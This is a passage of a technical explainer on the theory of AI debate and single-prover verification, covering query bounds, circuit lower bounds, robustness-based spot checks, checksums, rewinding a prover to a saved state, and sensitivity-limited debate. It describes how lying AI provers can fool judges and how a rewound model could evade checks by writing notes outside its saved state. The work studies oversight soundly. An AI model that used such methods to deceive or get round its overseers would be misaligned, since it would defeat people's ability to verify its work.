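In general, the judge reads a pointer of log(size) bits, rounded up, plus three more bits, where size is the number of gates in the circuit. For the parity of eight facts, this saves just two reads, and only if the circuit can use XOR gates. Morizumi (2015) notes in *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* that without XOR and its negation, the smallest circuit for the parity of n bits has exactly 3(n − 1) gates. For eight facts that is 21 gates, so the pointer takes five bits and the judge reads eight bits in total, the same number as reading every fact.

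The saving is much larger for the ledger. Computing its parity takes 1,048,575 XOR gates, so the pointer has 20 bits and the judge reads 23 bits. This is 18 fewer than in the midpoint game, though Alice has to write far more.

Checking the claim that at least 60% of the entries are 1 takes a larger circuit. Counting the 1s with ordinary binary adders takes about five gates per entry, or 5.2 million in all, so the pointer is 23 bits long.

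| Claim about the ledger | Judge alone | Fewest reads any debate could need | Reads in the debates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some entry is 1 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 21 |
| Every entry is 0 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 21 |
| At least 60% are 1 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 26 |
| The number of 1s is even | 1,048,576 | 21 | 23 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a third debater would help with some claims. For the parity of the ledger, a third debater could save at most two reads, because the minimum of 21 reads depends on how much of the ledger the judge can reach, not on the number of debaters.

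### Which claims need only about log n reads

A claim with a polynomial-size circuit needs a number of reads proportional to log n, because the logarithm of n^c is c times log n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the claims that need O(log n) reads, meaning at most some constant times log n, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly, which includes many harder claims.

The "/poly" means that the machine receives advice, an extra string that may depend on the input's length but not its contents, and whose length may grow only polynomially. The theorem has to include advice because debate query complexity treats each n separately, and the judge may use a different method for each. Suppose a claim is true of every ledger of length n if the n-th computer program eventually halts, and false of every ledger of that length otherwise. No algorithm can decide this claim for all n. But for any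 given n the answer is fixed, so a judge with the right answer built in reads nothing, and a computer can decide the claim with one bit of advice.

One half of the proof starts from the theorem that Irving and colleagues applied to AI debate. By that theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a debate of polynomial length with a judge who runs in polynomial time. That judge may read the whole debate, but for each input length n, a circuit of m gates can do the same work, where m is polynomial in n. The provers first hold this debate. Alice then writes out the value of every gate in the old judge's circuit, and Bob points to a gate he claims is wrong. The new judge reads log m + 3 bits to check that gate.

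Repeating this trick on the new judge would not reduce the number of reads further. The new judge must be able to go to any of the m gates Bob might name, so its circuit would again need about m gates or more.

The other half of the proof starts from a judge who needs only a · log n reads, for some constant a. Such a judge can reach fewer than n^a positions, so the advice can be a table of polynomial length that lists which position to read after each series of answers and which verdict to give at the end.

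The definition sets no limit on k, so the debate might still be extremely long. But the provers can skip any round in which the judge would read neither bit, which leaves at most n^a rounds. For each skipped round, the honest prover imagines that the opponent wrote a 0 and works out its own reply. This is safe because the honest prover's strategy beats every opponent, including one who did write a 0. A computer with polynomial memory can then work out who wins, as with any open debate of polynomial length.

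The theorem covers a very large class of claims, but almost all claims fall outside it, by the same kind of counting argument as for proofs of proximity. A judge with ℓ reads can be written as a table with 2^ℓ verdicts and fewer than 2^ℓ positions, and there are far fewer such tables than claims unless ℓ is close to n. For almost every claim about the ledger, the judge of a debate must read all but about twenty of the ledger's bits, so the provers barely help.

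The constant in O(log n) also matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an input of a million bits takes only around 20 queries, however hard the problem is to compute. That is about right for claims whose circuits have a few gates per entry. But a computation on the ledger that uses 1,048,576 bits of memory may run for 2^1,048,576 steps. The midpoint game then has about a million rounds, each with a snapshot of about a million bits, so its transcript has about 2^40 bits. If the old judge's circuit has 1,000 gates per transcript bit, it has about 2^50 gates, and the new judge reads 53 bits. This is still very few for such a computation, but more than twice the published figure.

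### One debate that fits two sets of facts

Randomness reduces the judge's reading very little here, though it often helps a great deal elsewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a claim depends on every fact, a judge who tosses coins and errs with probability at most 1/3 must still read at least log n − 3 bits, which is 17 bits for the ledger.

The proof constructs a debate that could happen on either of two ledgers. If the claim depends on entry i, there are two ledgers that differ only in that entry, with the claim false on the first and true on the second. Prover 0 plays as an honest prover would on the first ledger, and Prover 1 plays as an honest prover would on the second. The same debate therefore has an honest Prover 0 and a lying Prover 1 on the first ledger, and the reverse on the second. The judge must give opposite verdicts in the two cases but sees identical debates,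 so only reading entry i can tell them apart.

There is one such pair of ledgers for each of the n entries. Once the coin flips are fixed, a judge who makes fewer than log n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 positions. For more than 7/8 of the pairs, the judge therefore cannot reach the entry that matters and gives both ledgers the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. For a random ledger from a random pair, the judge errs with probability at least 7/16, which is more than 1/3.

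The same steps give a slightly higher bound. To keep the error down to 1/3, the judge must be able to reach at least a third of the entries. For the ledger that is 349,526 entries, and being able to reach that many takes 19 reads. With a single prover the judge had to read that many entries, but with two provers it only has to be able to read any one of them, and the provers choose which ones it reads.

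Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show how to remove the coins. If a judge with coins makes q reads in a debate of k rounds, there is a debate for the same claim whose judge uses no coins and makes at most

q + log(2k + n) + 10

reads. Alice works out what the original judge would decide for each of 12(2k + n) well-chosen settings of the coins, takes the majority, and lets Bob cross-examine the whole calculation. When k is polynomial in n, coins can therefore save no more than a constant factor.

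All this is consistent with the older theorem that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE after reading a constant number of bits of a debate, because that theorem doesn't count the bits of the facts that the judge reads. Given the two ledgers that differ in entry i, that judge sees the difference before reading any of the debate. If a judge could read only three bits in total, including the facts, there would be at most seven positions it might read for each outcome of the coins, depending on the values it found. Averaged over the entries, its chance of reading the one that differs would be at most 7 in 1,048,576.

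In PCPs of proximity, reading the facts also counts toward the number of queries, yet the judge can still read very few bits. The lower bound does not apply because a judge who may accept nearly true claims can give the same verdict on two sets of facts that differ in a single entry.

### What a higher bound would prove about circuits

Since log(size) + 3 reads are always enough, a claim that needs many reads cannot have a small circuit. Suppose somebody proved that some claim needs at least log n + 6 reads. Then, leaving out the rounding of the pointer's length,

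log n + 6 ≤ log(size) + 3,

so every circuit for the claim has at least 8n gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out that this would be a breakthrough, because the best lower bound known for any explicit problem was about 5n. By "explicit" they mean a specific problem in P or NP. Most functions need enormous circuits, but proving it for a particular one is notoriously hard.

The proven bound of more than log n reads tells us nothing new about circuits, because it implies a size of only about n/8, while counting wires gives n − 1. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) include the short wire-counting proof in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*. Connecting n facts and s gates into one piece takes at least n + s − 1 wires, and s gates with two inputs each can take in at most 2s wires, so s is at least n − 1. The seven XOR gates in the example are therefore the fewest possible.

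*Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best lower bound as 3.1n gates for circuits with all kinds of two-input gates, and 5n for circuits without XOR gates. The 3.1n bound is the better comparison because cross-examination works with any two-input gate, since the judge only has to look up what the gate should output. In February 2026, a bound of log n + 6 reads would therefore have set a new record even with the rounding included, because it still implies more than 4n gates of any kind.

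Neither record stood for long. Yianni and Allahyar report that Mishra and Santhanam raised the bound for all two-input gates to 4n − O(log n), for a function in P. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published its proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Part of that proof is a lower bound for networks that test whether all the items in a list are different. A day later, Weis used it to show that some problem in P needs more than any constant times n gates. Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, gives the bound as

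Ω(n · (log n)^η)

for some constant η greater than zero, and extends it to certain encodings of satisfiability problems. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) adds a proof, checked in Lean, that carries OpenAI's network bound over to ordinary two-input circuits.

So proving a lower bound of 8n gates would no longer be a breakthrough for long inputs. Improving on the new bound would require showing that an explicit claim needs more than about log n + η · log log n reads, not just log n plus a constant. Little has changed for inputs of realistic size, however. Nobody has given a value for η, but if it were 0.1 and the hidden constant were 1, the new bound would pass 8n only when n exceeded 2 to the power of a billion. With the rounding included, proving that some explicit claim about the ledger needs 27 reads would still show that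 circuits for that claim have more than eight million gates, about twice what the bound of Mishra and Santhanam gives at that size.

The new circuit bounds do not raise the number of reads that any debate needs. A small circuit gives a debate with few reads, but such a debate can exist without a small circuit. Deciding who wins a large board game takes a number of reads proportional to log n, although most theorists expect that no polynomial-size circuit can do it. Testing a list for repeats also takes few reads. If the ledger is treated as a list of 32,768 items of 32 bits each, the prover who says that two items are the same uses 30 bits to name them. The other prover uses five bits to name a place where they differ, and the judge compares the two items' bits at that place. The judge reads 37 bits in total, and nobody has to write out a circuit.

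### From bits to human effort

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the human effort needed to check an AI system's work by debate grows with log n, not with the difficulty of the work. They call this strong theoretical support for debate as a practical method. The theorems show that the amount a judge must read need not limit debate, but the practical conclusion depends on assumptions that a real debate might not meet.

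The number of bits read is a poor measure of human effort. Of the 23 reads in the parity debate, 20 only locate the position Bob is pointing to. On a screen, a link would replace those 20 reads, and the person would need to look at just three values. Counted this way, human effort does not grow with n, which agrees with the constant number of human answers in doubly-efficient debate. But a single fact might be whether a clinical trial has a serious flaw, which could take a specialist all day to settle.

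The model also assumes that the judge never misreads anything. If the judge misreads one bit of a 20-bit pointer, they check the wrong gate, where Alice's value is probably correct. A judge who misreads each bit with probability 1% reads all 23 correctly only 79% of the time. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority raises this to 99.3%, for 69 reads. But repetition helps only with random errors. If a judge consistently gets one kind of question wrong, a dishonest Bob can look for a correct step of that kind and point to it. He needs only one such step among a million to win, because he chooses where the judge looks.

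For claims outside P, the theorem also assumes that Alice can write out the judge's reasoning gate by gate. She can do this when the judge is a known algorithm, but nobody has a circuit for a person's reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a person, or a language model whose workings the debaters cannot use. They report no experiments, and also leave open whether debates between real language models need as few reads as the theory predicts.

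This model doesn't count the length of the debate, though that could easily demand more resources than anything else. If the circuit for a claim about the ledger has n³ gates, the judge reads only 63 bits, but Alice has to write about 10^18 bits, which would take her 36 years at a billion bits per second. Bob needs a similar amount of computation to find her first false value.

The provers in the model have unlimited computing power. Parity doesn't require this, since both provers only have to run a circuit of about a million gates. But in the debate with 53 reads, the honest prover has to know the state halfway through a computation of 2^1,048,576 steps. Unlimited power also removes the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob can always find the false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a logarithmic number of reads is still enough when both debaters have limited computing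 power and Bob may be unable to find the error.

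## Checking one prover without an honest opponent, July to October 2026

A debate protects the judge only if one of the provers argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that a developer would need two equally capable AI models with good reasons to oppose each other, at least one of them truthful. The need for a truthful model worries them most. Guan and colleagues add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. Both groups look for ways to check a single prover when the computation includes questions to a black box, such as human judgement.

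### When every answer matters

No method can do this for every computation. With one prover, checking the claim that all 1,048,576 people's answers are "no" takes at least 349,526 questions. That bound holds for a liar with unlimited computing power, so a judge might do better against a liar with limited time. If the liar is limited in this way and the computation has no black box, a judge can use hash functions to check t steps in a time that grows only as a power of log t.

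In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024), where "ROM" means "random oracle model", Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that limiting what a dishonest prover can do does not help the judge when the computation consults a random black box. For some computations of t steps, no single prover can convince a judge whose number of questions grows more slowly than t, however long they talk.

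The proof extends the earlier replay argument. To take parity as an example, suppose the black box gives a random yes or no to each of 1,048,576 questions, and a liar claims that the number of yeses is even when it is odd. The liar picks one question at random, pretends that its answer is the opposite, and otherwise follows the honest prover's program. As before, a judge who asks only a few of the questions will probably not ask that one. The liar does no more work than an honest prover, so limiting its computing time doesn't stop it.

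Barbara and colleagues also proved a minimum length for the prover's message. Suppose the prover claims that, for some 100-bit string, the black box answers 0 to each of 100 questions built from that string. There are 2^100 candidate strings but only about a million possible 20-bit messages. Even if the judge asked a million questions after each possible message, that would make only about 2^40 different questions in all, leaving almost every candidate unexamined. In general, the message cannot be much shorter than the string, even if the judge may ask many more than t questions.

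Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, had already proved similar limits for written proofs that the judge samples.

However, people's answers are not random. Barbara and colleagues note in a talk about their result that if a black box is easy to predict, the parties can learn its behaviour and use an ordinary proof. The barrier therefore leaves two options, restricting the computation or restricting the black box, and Chen and colleagues try both.

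### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers change. Suppose an AI system reports that most of 10,000 customer complaints were justified, and human reviewers would judge 6,000 of them justified. At least 1,000 of the reviewers' answers would have to change to overturn the majority, so the conclusion is ε-robust for any ε below 10%.

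Suppose the prover has written down all the answers and can no longer change them. An ordinary proof can convince the judge that these answers lead to the stated conclusion, because that step doesn't involve the black box. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, since fewer wrong answers could not have changed it. The judge checks randomly chosen answers against the black box. This is the earlier test of "every entry is 0", with wrong answers in place of nonzero entries. If the conclusion is false and ε is 1%, 200 checks miss every wrong answer at most 13.4% of the time, however long the list is.

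The prover could commit to the list by sending it, but then the judge would have to read all of it. The first protocol of Chen and colleagues instead uses a proof of proximity, with the list of questions and answers in place of the facts. The judge in such a proof normally looks up a few facts directly, but here it has to ask the prover for the entries, and the prover may lie about them too.

The judge therefore checks each entry's answer by asking the black box the same question. It also checks that the computation asks that question at that point, which an ordinary interactive proof can show if the questions depend only on the original input. Any entry that passes both checks comes from the true list, which is far from every list that would support a false conclusion. The proof of proximity then exposes a false conclusion with about 1/ε questions to the black box.

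### When later questions depend on earlier answers

In many computations, later questions depend on earlier answers. In a review of 1,000 studies, for example, people might first say which ones have serious flaws, then answer questions about the rest. The judge would need the first-stage answers to know whether a second-stage question is the right one.

The judge could ask for another proof of proximity, but it would show only that the second-stage questions follow from some list close to the true first-stage answers. With a tolerance of 1%, a liar can change up to ten of the 1,000 answers in more than 10^23 ways, and each version may lead to different second-stage questions. The liar can wait to hear which second-stage entries the judge wants to see, then use a version of the first stage that makes those entries look right, so the judge is no longer sampling from a fixed list.

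To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the prover send a checksum of each stage's list at the start. For a list of numbers in which a liar may change only one entry, two totals are enough:

- the sum of the entries;
- the sum of each entry multiplied by its position.

Two lists that each differ from the true one in a single entry differ from each other in at most two places. If their plain sums agree, one list is higher than the other by some amount in one place and lower by the same amount in the second. Their weighted sums then differ by that amount times the distance between the two places, so no two such lists can match on both totals. Allowing for ten changed entries takes 20 totals, with the additional ones weighted by higher powers of the position.

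At every stage, the prover must now also show that the list matches its checksum. Only one list close to the true one can match, so a dishonest prover must commit to that list before learning what the judge will inspect. The input determines the first-stage questions, the committed first-stage list determines the second-stage questions, and so on. The total changes across all stages stay within the fraction ε, so robustness guarantees the right conclusion.

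The extra stages require more questions to the black box because they share the tolerance. With three stages and an ε of 1%, the proofs use tolerances of one third of 1%, two thirds of 1%, and 1%. Ignoring constant factors, these require 300, 150 and 100 questions, or 550 in total, compared with 100 for a single stage.

A third protocol uses a hash tree to commit the prover to the whole list. The prover computes a short fingerprint of the list and sends it to the judge. The prover can later reveal any entry with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. Changing an entry afterwards would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for a good hash function. The prover then proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint, that each question in the list follows from the earlier answers, and that the list leads to the stated conclusion. The judge checks 2/ε random entries,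 or 200 at an ε of 1%, however many stages there are. This protocol works only against liars limited to polynomial computing time.

### A black box that is a polynomial

In their fourth protocol, Chen and colleagues drop robustness and restrict the black box instead. They assume that its answers are values of a low-degree polynomial and that the judge may also ask for values at points the original computation never uses. The judge then needs to ask only one question.

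Suppose the computation asks a million questions. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer. If F is correct, F(z) is the black box's answer to G(z) for every z. The judge picks a random z, has the prover reveal G(z) and F(z), asks the black box G(z), and checks that the answer is F(z). If any of the million answers is wrong, F differs from the correct polynomial, and with a black box of degree 20 the two agree for at most about 20 million values of z. If z can take 2^128 values, the judge misses the error with probability below 10^(−31).

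The barrier of Barbara and colleagues depends on a liar being able to change one answer and leave the rest alone. A liar can't do that in this protocol, because two different low-degree polynomials differ almost everywhere. The protocol still relies on the liar having limited computing time, and Barbara and colleagues conjecture that limiting only the number of questions a liar may ask would not be enough.

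Any database can be written as a low-degree polynomial. The ledger of 1,048,576 entries becomes a polynomial in 20 variables that gives the original entries when every variable is 0 or 1. A judge could then verify even the ledger's parity with one question, which asks for the polynomial's value at a random point. But computing that value generally requires combining every entry of the ledger, and the count of one question leaves out this work, which somebody the judge trusts has to do. The method fails altogether for human judgement, as Shamir's proof does, because people have no answers at such points. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards black boxes that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

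### Restoring the prover to a saved state

In October 2026, Guan and colleagues found a way to fix the list without checksums or hash functions. Their prover is an AI model on a machine that the judge controls, so the judge can save and restore the model's state.

The prover first computes all its answers and an encoded record of every step of the computation, and keeps both in memory. The judge then saves the prover's state. The judge asks for entry 17 and notes the answer, then restores the saved state and asks for entry 500,000. The restored state contains no record of the first question, so the second answer cannot depend on it.

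This works even if a dishonest prover never wrote a list. From the saved state, the prover would give a particular answer to each possible question, and those answers form a fixed list that the judge can check as if the prover had written it down. The judge reads a few places in the encoded record to verify the computation, then compares about 1/ε answers with the black box.

Separate provers who can't communicate offer similar protection, and Guan and colleagues prove that the two settings allow a judge to verify the same claims. But replacing a rewound prover with two separate ones can make a lie much harder to catch. The first prover answers all the questions, and the judge repeats a randomly chosen one to the second. If the original protocol uses 100 questions and misses a lie at most a third of the time, the two-prover version is guaranteed only to miss it at most 99.3% of the time.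 The judge would have to run it about 165 times to restore the original guarantee.

Rewinding fails if the prover can store anything outside the saved state. A model that writes notes to a file or sends messages to another system could record each question before the judge restores the saved state, then use the record to adjust its next answer. The saved state must also include any random numbers the model will use. A developer who runs the model on an isolated machine can meet these conditions, but a customer who reaches it over the internet cannot verify that they are met.

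Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Questions to the black box | Liars it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of proximity, questions known in advance | 1/ε | all |
| Proofs of proximity with checksums, d stages | d/ε | all |
| Hash tree | 1/ε | those with polynomial time |
| Black box that is a polynomial | 1 | those with polynomial time |
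| Rewinding | 1/ε | those with no memory outside the saved state |

Rewinding also reduces the judge's running time. In the protocols based on proofs of proximity, that time grows with the size and depth of the computation. With rewinding, the judge prepares by reading the description of the computation once, and can reuse that preparation for every input. After that, the judge's time depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. The honest prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation.

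### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their black box was a small classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels of an image and is right on 59.4% of random views. The computation queried the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether more than half of the guesses matched a given digit.

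The experiment used 50 images, with between 256 and 67,108,864 views per image. The error level was 2⁻⁴⁰, so the judge would miss a lie at most about once in a trillion runs. Median robustness was between 30% and 32% at every size, so the judge's median number of questions barely changed, ranging from 74 to 80, with 76 typical. At the largest size, the judge asked 840,000 times fewer questions than the full computation would require.

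| Views | Judge's questions (median) | Judge's time compared with running the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 1.17 times as long |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

Checking became faster than computing at about seven million views. The threshold was this high because Guan and colleagues had stored the classifier's answers in advance, so each question took only a table lookup. If a person needed one minute per answer, checking would save time even at the smallest size, where 76 answers would take an hour and a quarter and all 256 would take more than four hours. At the largest sizes, the honest prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation.

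The experiment measured how much work it took to check honest provers, all of which passed. Each prover was a specially written program, not a language model, and restoring its state took almost no work. A language model would have to copy its state before every question.

This computation didn't need a prover, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. A judge could ask the classifier about a random sample of views and take the majority. At a robustness of 31%, about 115 views would be enough to match the protocol's error level. The protocol is useful when the computation does more with the answers than count them, or when it uses them to choose later questions.

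A second experiment replaced the cryptographic commitments in an existing proof system for the hash function BLAKE3 with rewinding. The prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the gain came from a lower security setting, which is safe because a lying prover gets one attempt in front of the judge instead of unlimited attempts in private.

### Which conclusions are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when the black box is human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few wrong answers could reverse doesn't mean much. Prover–estimator debate requires a similar property, stability.

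But people often care about conclusions that one answer can reverse. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract, where a judge must verify that every passage is correct. One bad passage makes this claim false, so for a contract of 1,000 passages the claim is not ε-robust for any ε of 0.1% or more. Guan and colleagues describe a system that reads hundreds of pages of records to determine which laws a company has broken. If one page proves a violation, the prover can direct the judge to it. But if the system reports no violation, one overlooked page could make the report wrong, and spot checks would probably miss that page.

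Chen and colleagues suggest making such tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but not against a liar who chooses which answers to falsify. If five people judge each of the 1,000 passages, a liar can reverse the conclusion by changing three of the 5,000 answers, all about the same passage. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person judges each passage, so repetition makes this claim less robust by the protocols' definition. Chen and colleagues leave open how to develop a theory of redundancy.

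The judge also has to know in advance that the computation is robust, since none of the protocols checks this. A majority vote is robust when 60% of the answers are yes, but not when 50.01% are. Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input, which rules out a simple majority vote unless something excludes close results. Guan and colleagues require it only for the input at hand. In their experiment, they calculated robustness from the complete set of answers, which a judge who needs the protocol would not have, and chose images whose votes were not close.

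Human error causes a further difficulty, because the judge rejects the prover after a single wrong answer. In the model, the honest prover can query the same black box, which always gives the same reply. An AI system would usually have to predict what people will say. If it is wrong about 1% of the questions, it fails at least one of 200 checks 87% of the time, even when its conclusion is correct. With an error rate of 0.1%, it still fails 18% of the time. The judge could tolerate a few mismatches, as in the audit protocol for graders who disagree, but would then need more checks to catch a liar.

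## Arguments too sensitive for debate to check, October 2026

Spot checks on a single prover work only when a few wrong answers cannot reverse the conclusion. A debate avoids this restriction if the honest opponent always knows which answer is wrong, but not if he has to search for it. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) describe a debate for an opponent who cannot tell which part of an argument is false. They also prove that no other debate can make his search much shorter as long as human judgement is treated as a black box.

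In their example, an AI agent called Alice has carried out a social science study and says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 are correct and support it. Her opponent, Bob, has not checked any of them. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. With more papers, if Alice still claimed two-thirds of them, this minimum chance would approach one in four, the share that a liar had to overturn in the earlier example of drug studies.

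Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper among those 50 would eliminate the majority, so Bob's chance of finding the lie may be as low as 1 in 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 papers, his chance may be as low as 1 in 99.

### Measuring sensitivity

The numbers 4, 50 and 99 are values of fractional block sensitivity, which depends on Alice's answers and on the rule that combines them, such as "most of the papers". A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims changes the conclusion. When Alice says 66 of 99 papers are favourable, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

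To find the sensitivity, give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ (rho), is the largest total weight that this allows:

ρ = max Σ w(B), where Σ w(B) over the blocks containing i is at most 1 for every subclaim i.

This is a linear program, and it has a dual that puts weights on the subclaims instead. Each subclaim i gets a weight t(i) of zero or more, and the weights inside every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total is again ρ:

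ρ = min Σ t(i), where Σ t(i) over the subclaims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

The first total, Σ w(B), cannot exceed the second, Σ t(i). Multiplying each w(B) by the sum of the t(i) in its block does not decrease the first total, because each such sum is at least 1. When the same products are grouped by subclaim, each t(i) is multiplied by at most 1, so their total is at most Σ t(i). By linear programming duality, the largest possible first total equals the smallest possible second total.

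When 66 of 99 papers are favourable, the first program can give equal weight to every set of 17 favourable papers. Each favourable paper belongs to 17/66 of these sets, so the total weight can reach 66/17, or about 3.9. In the dual, each favourable paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0, which also adds up to 66/17. The totals match, so both solutions are optimal and ρ is 66/17. When the conclusion needs all 99 papers, each paper is a sensitive block on its own, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 99. In general, when Alice says that all parts of an AND hold, ρ is the number of parts.

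The two programs describe a game in which a liar chooses a sensitive block of false answers and Bob chooses one subclaim to inspect. A liar who picks blocks with probabilities proportional to w(B) makes each subclaim false with probability at most 1/ρ. If Bob picks subclaims with probabilities proportional to t(i), he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever block the liar chose.

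*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) relates this measure to certificates. If every weight has to be 0 or 1, the first program gives the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, and the dual gives the size of the smallest certificate. With 66 favourable papers, these numbers are 3 and 50. A judge who wants certainty must therefore see 50 favourable papers, although a judge who samples has a fair chance of exposing a lie after reading a handful. Scott Aaronson introduced a nearly identical measure in 2008. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines it as the expected number of queries a randomised verifier needs.

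Bob sometimes does best by checking some subclaims more often than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that Alice's data are genuine. That subclaim is a sensitive block on its own, so it gets a weight of 1, while each of the 66 papers still gets 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so Bob should check the data about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time. If he chose among the 67 subclaims with equal probability, he would catch fake data in only one debate out of 67. Equal weights are enough for the robust computations in *How to Avoid Debate*, because a conclusion that survives changes to any fraction ε of the answers has sensitivity at most 1/ε.

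### Splitting a claim and sampling a part

Before the debate, the parties agree on a combining rule, a number of levels d and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice says whether the main claim is true. At each level:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers yes or no to each. She loses immediately if the rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what she said about the current claim.
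2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, he objects and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights. It becomes the current claim.

After d levels, a person answers the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if she gave the same answer.

Bob cannot win with a false objection if he has to justify it. He can justify a true one by listing sensitive blocks whose weights add up to more than ρ, and anyone who knows the rule can check the list. If the claim is split into q subclaims, he needs at most q blocks. Finding them may be harder than checking them, because there can be up to 2^q − 1 sensitive blocks. Splits therefore need few subclaims or a simple rule, such as a majority vote, whose weights follow from symmetry.

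An honest Alice always wins if she can split every claim within the limit and knows the answer to every subclaim. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, over three levels, she gives 297 answers in each debate, while the full argument has 970,299 subclaims at the bottom level.

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's first answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever she does. Suppose she is wrong about the current claim and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would make the rule give the correct conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. B is therefore a sensitive block, so its dual weights add up to at least 1. The dual weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice is then wrong about the next claim as well. This happens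 at all d levels with probability at least ρ^(−d), and at the end the person contradicts her. If she fails a check on the way, she loses sooner.

Bob needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but he doesn't need to know which of them are in B. Alice therefore gets no extra protection from an obfuscated argument, whose false step neither debater can find.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than that of prover–estimator debate, which requires the same kind of stability. Their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice, whereas a good estimator's strategy depends on how Alice plays. Chen, Li and Xun developed the new protocol after finding an error in the main theorem of prover–estimator debate. The July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects the definition of stability, which now means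 exactly that the sensitivity is at most ρ.

### What three levels cost

A small difference in sensitivity matters much more after several levels. The table shows three-level arguments with 99 subclaims in each split, and 3.9 is rounded up to 4.

| What Alice says at each level | Sensitivity | Chance of catching a lie in one debate | Debates needed to catch it with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
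| 66 of the 99 subclaims hold | 4 | at least 1 in 4³ = 64 | 293 |
| 50 of the 99 subclaims hold | 50 | at least 1 in 50³ = 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 subclaims hold | 99 | at least 1 in 99³ = 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

Each debate uses one human answer. In the last row, people would do better to answer all 970,299 bottom-level questions, since random sampling repeats some and misses others.

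Alice cannot avoid the limit by taking smaller steps. With a limit of 4, she could split a claim that depends on 64 things all being true into three levels of four subclaims each. Each split would have a sensitivity of 4, and Bob would find a single false part once in 64 debates. The protocol therefore allows arguments that depend on every step if they are short, because it limits ρ^d, the sensitivity raised to the number of levels. In the factoring example, where a liar says that RSA-2048 has no factor in either of two ranges, each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But there are about a thousand levels, so Bob's chance of reaching a factor by sampling is about 2^(−1000).

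The 99% figures also assume that an honest Alice never loses. As with spot checks, the judge could tolerate a few losses from an Alice who sometimes mispredicts the human's answer. But a liar may lose as few as one debate in 64, and if an honest Alice makes mistakes that often, the judge can't tell her from a liar by counting losses. For the claim in the second row, honest mistakes would have to be rarer than one in 125,000.

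### A second black box with the opposite answer

Li and colleagues prove that Bob cannot shorten this search by being cleverer. Their lower bound applies to a particular argument, written out as a tree whose lowest subclaims are questions to people. They combine Bob and the judge into one checker, who sees the whole tree, may talk to Alice for as long as they like, and may choose each question to people after hearing the previous answers. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ when people's answers come from some black box Y. Then for every checker who asks at most m questions, there is another black box N that reverses the answer to the main claim, yet

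|P(accept with Y) − P(accept with N)| ≤ m · ρ^(−d).

The proof constructs N by changing answers that the checker is unlikely to ask for. For a single split, suppose the checker divides its attention among the subclaims in fixed shares that add up to 1. If a sensitive block is chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the best weights w(B), each subclaim belongs to it with probability at most 1/ρ. The chosen block therefore receives at most 1/ρ of the attention on average, so at least one sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ.

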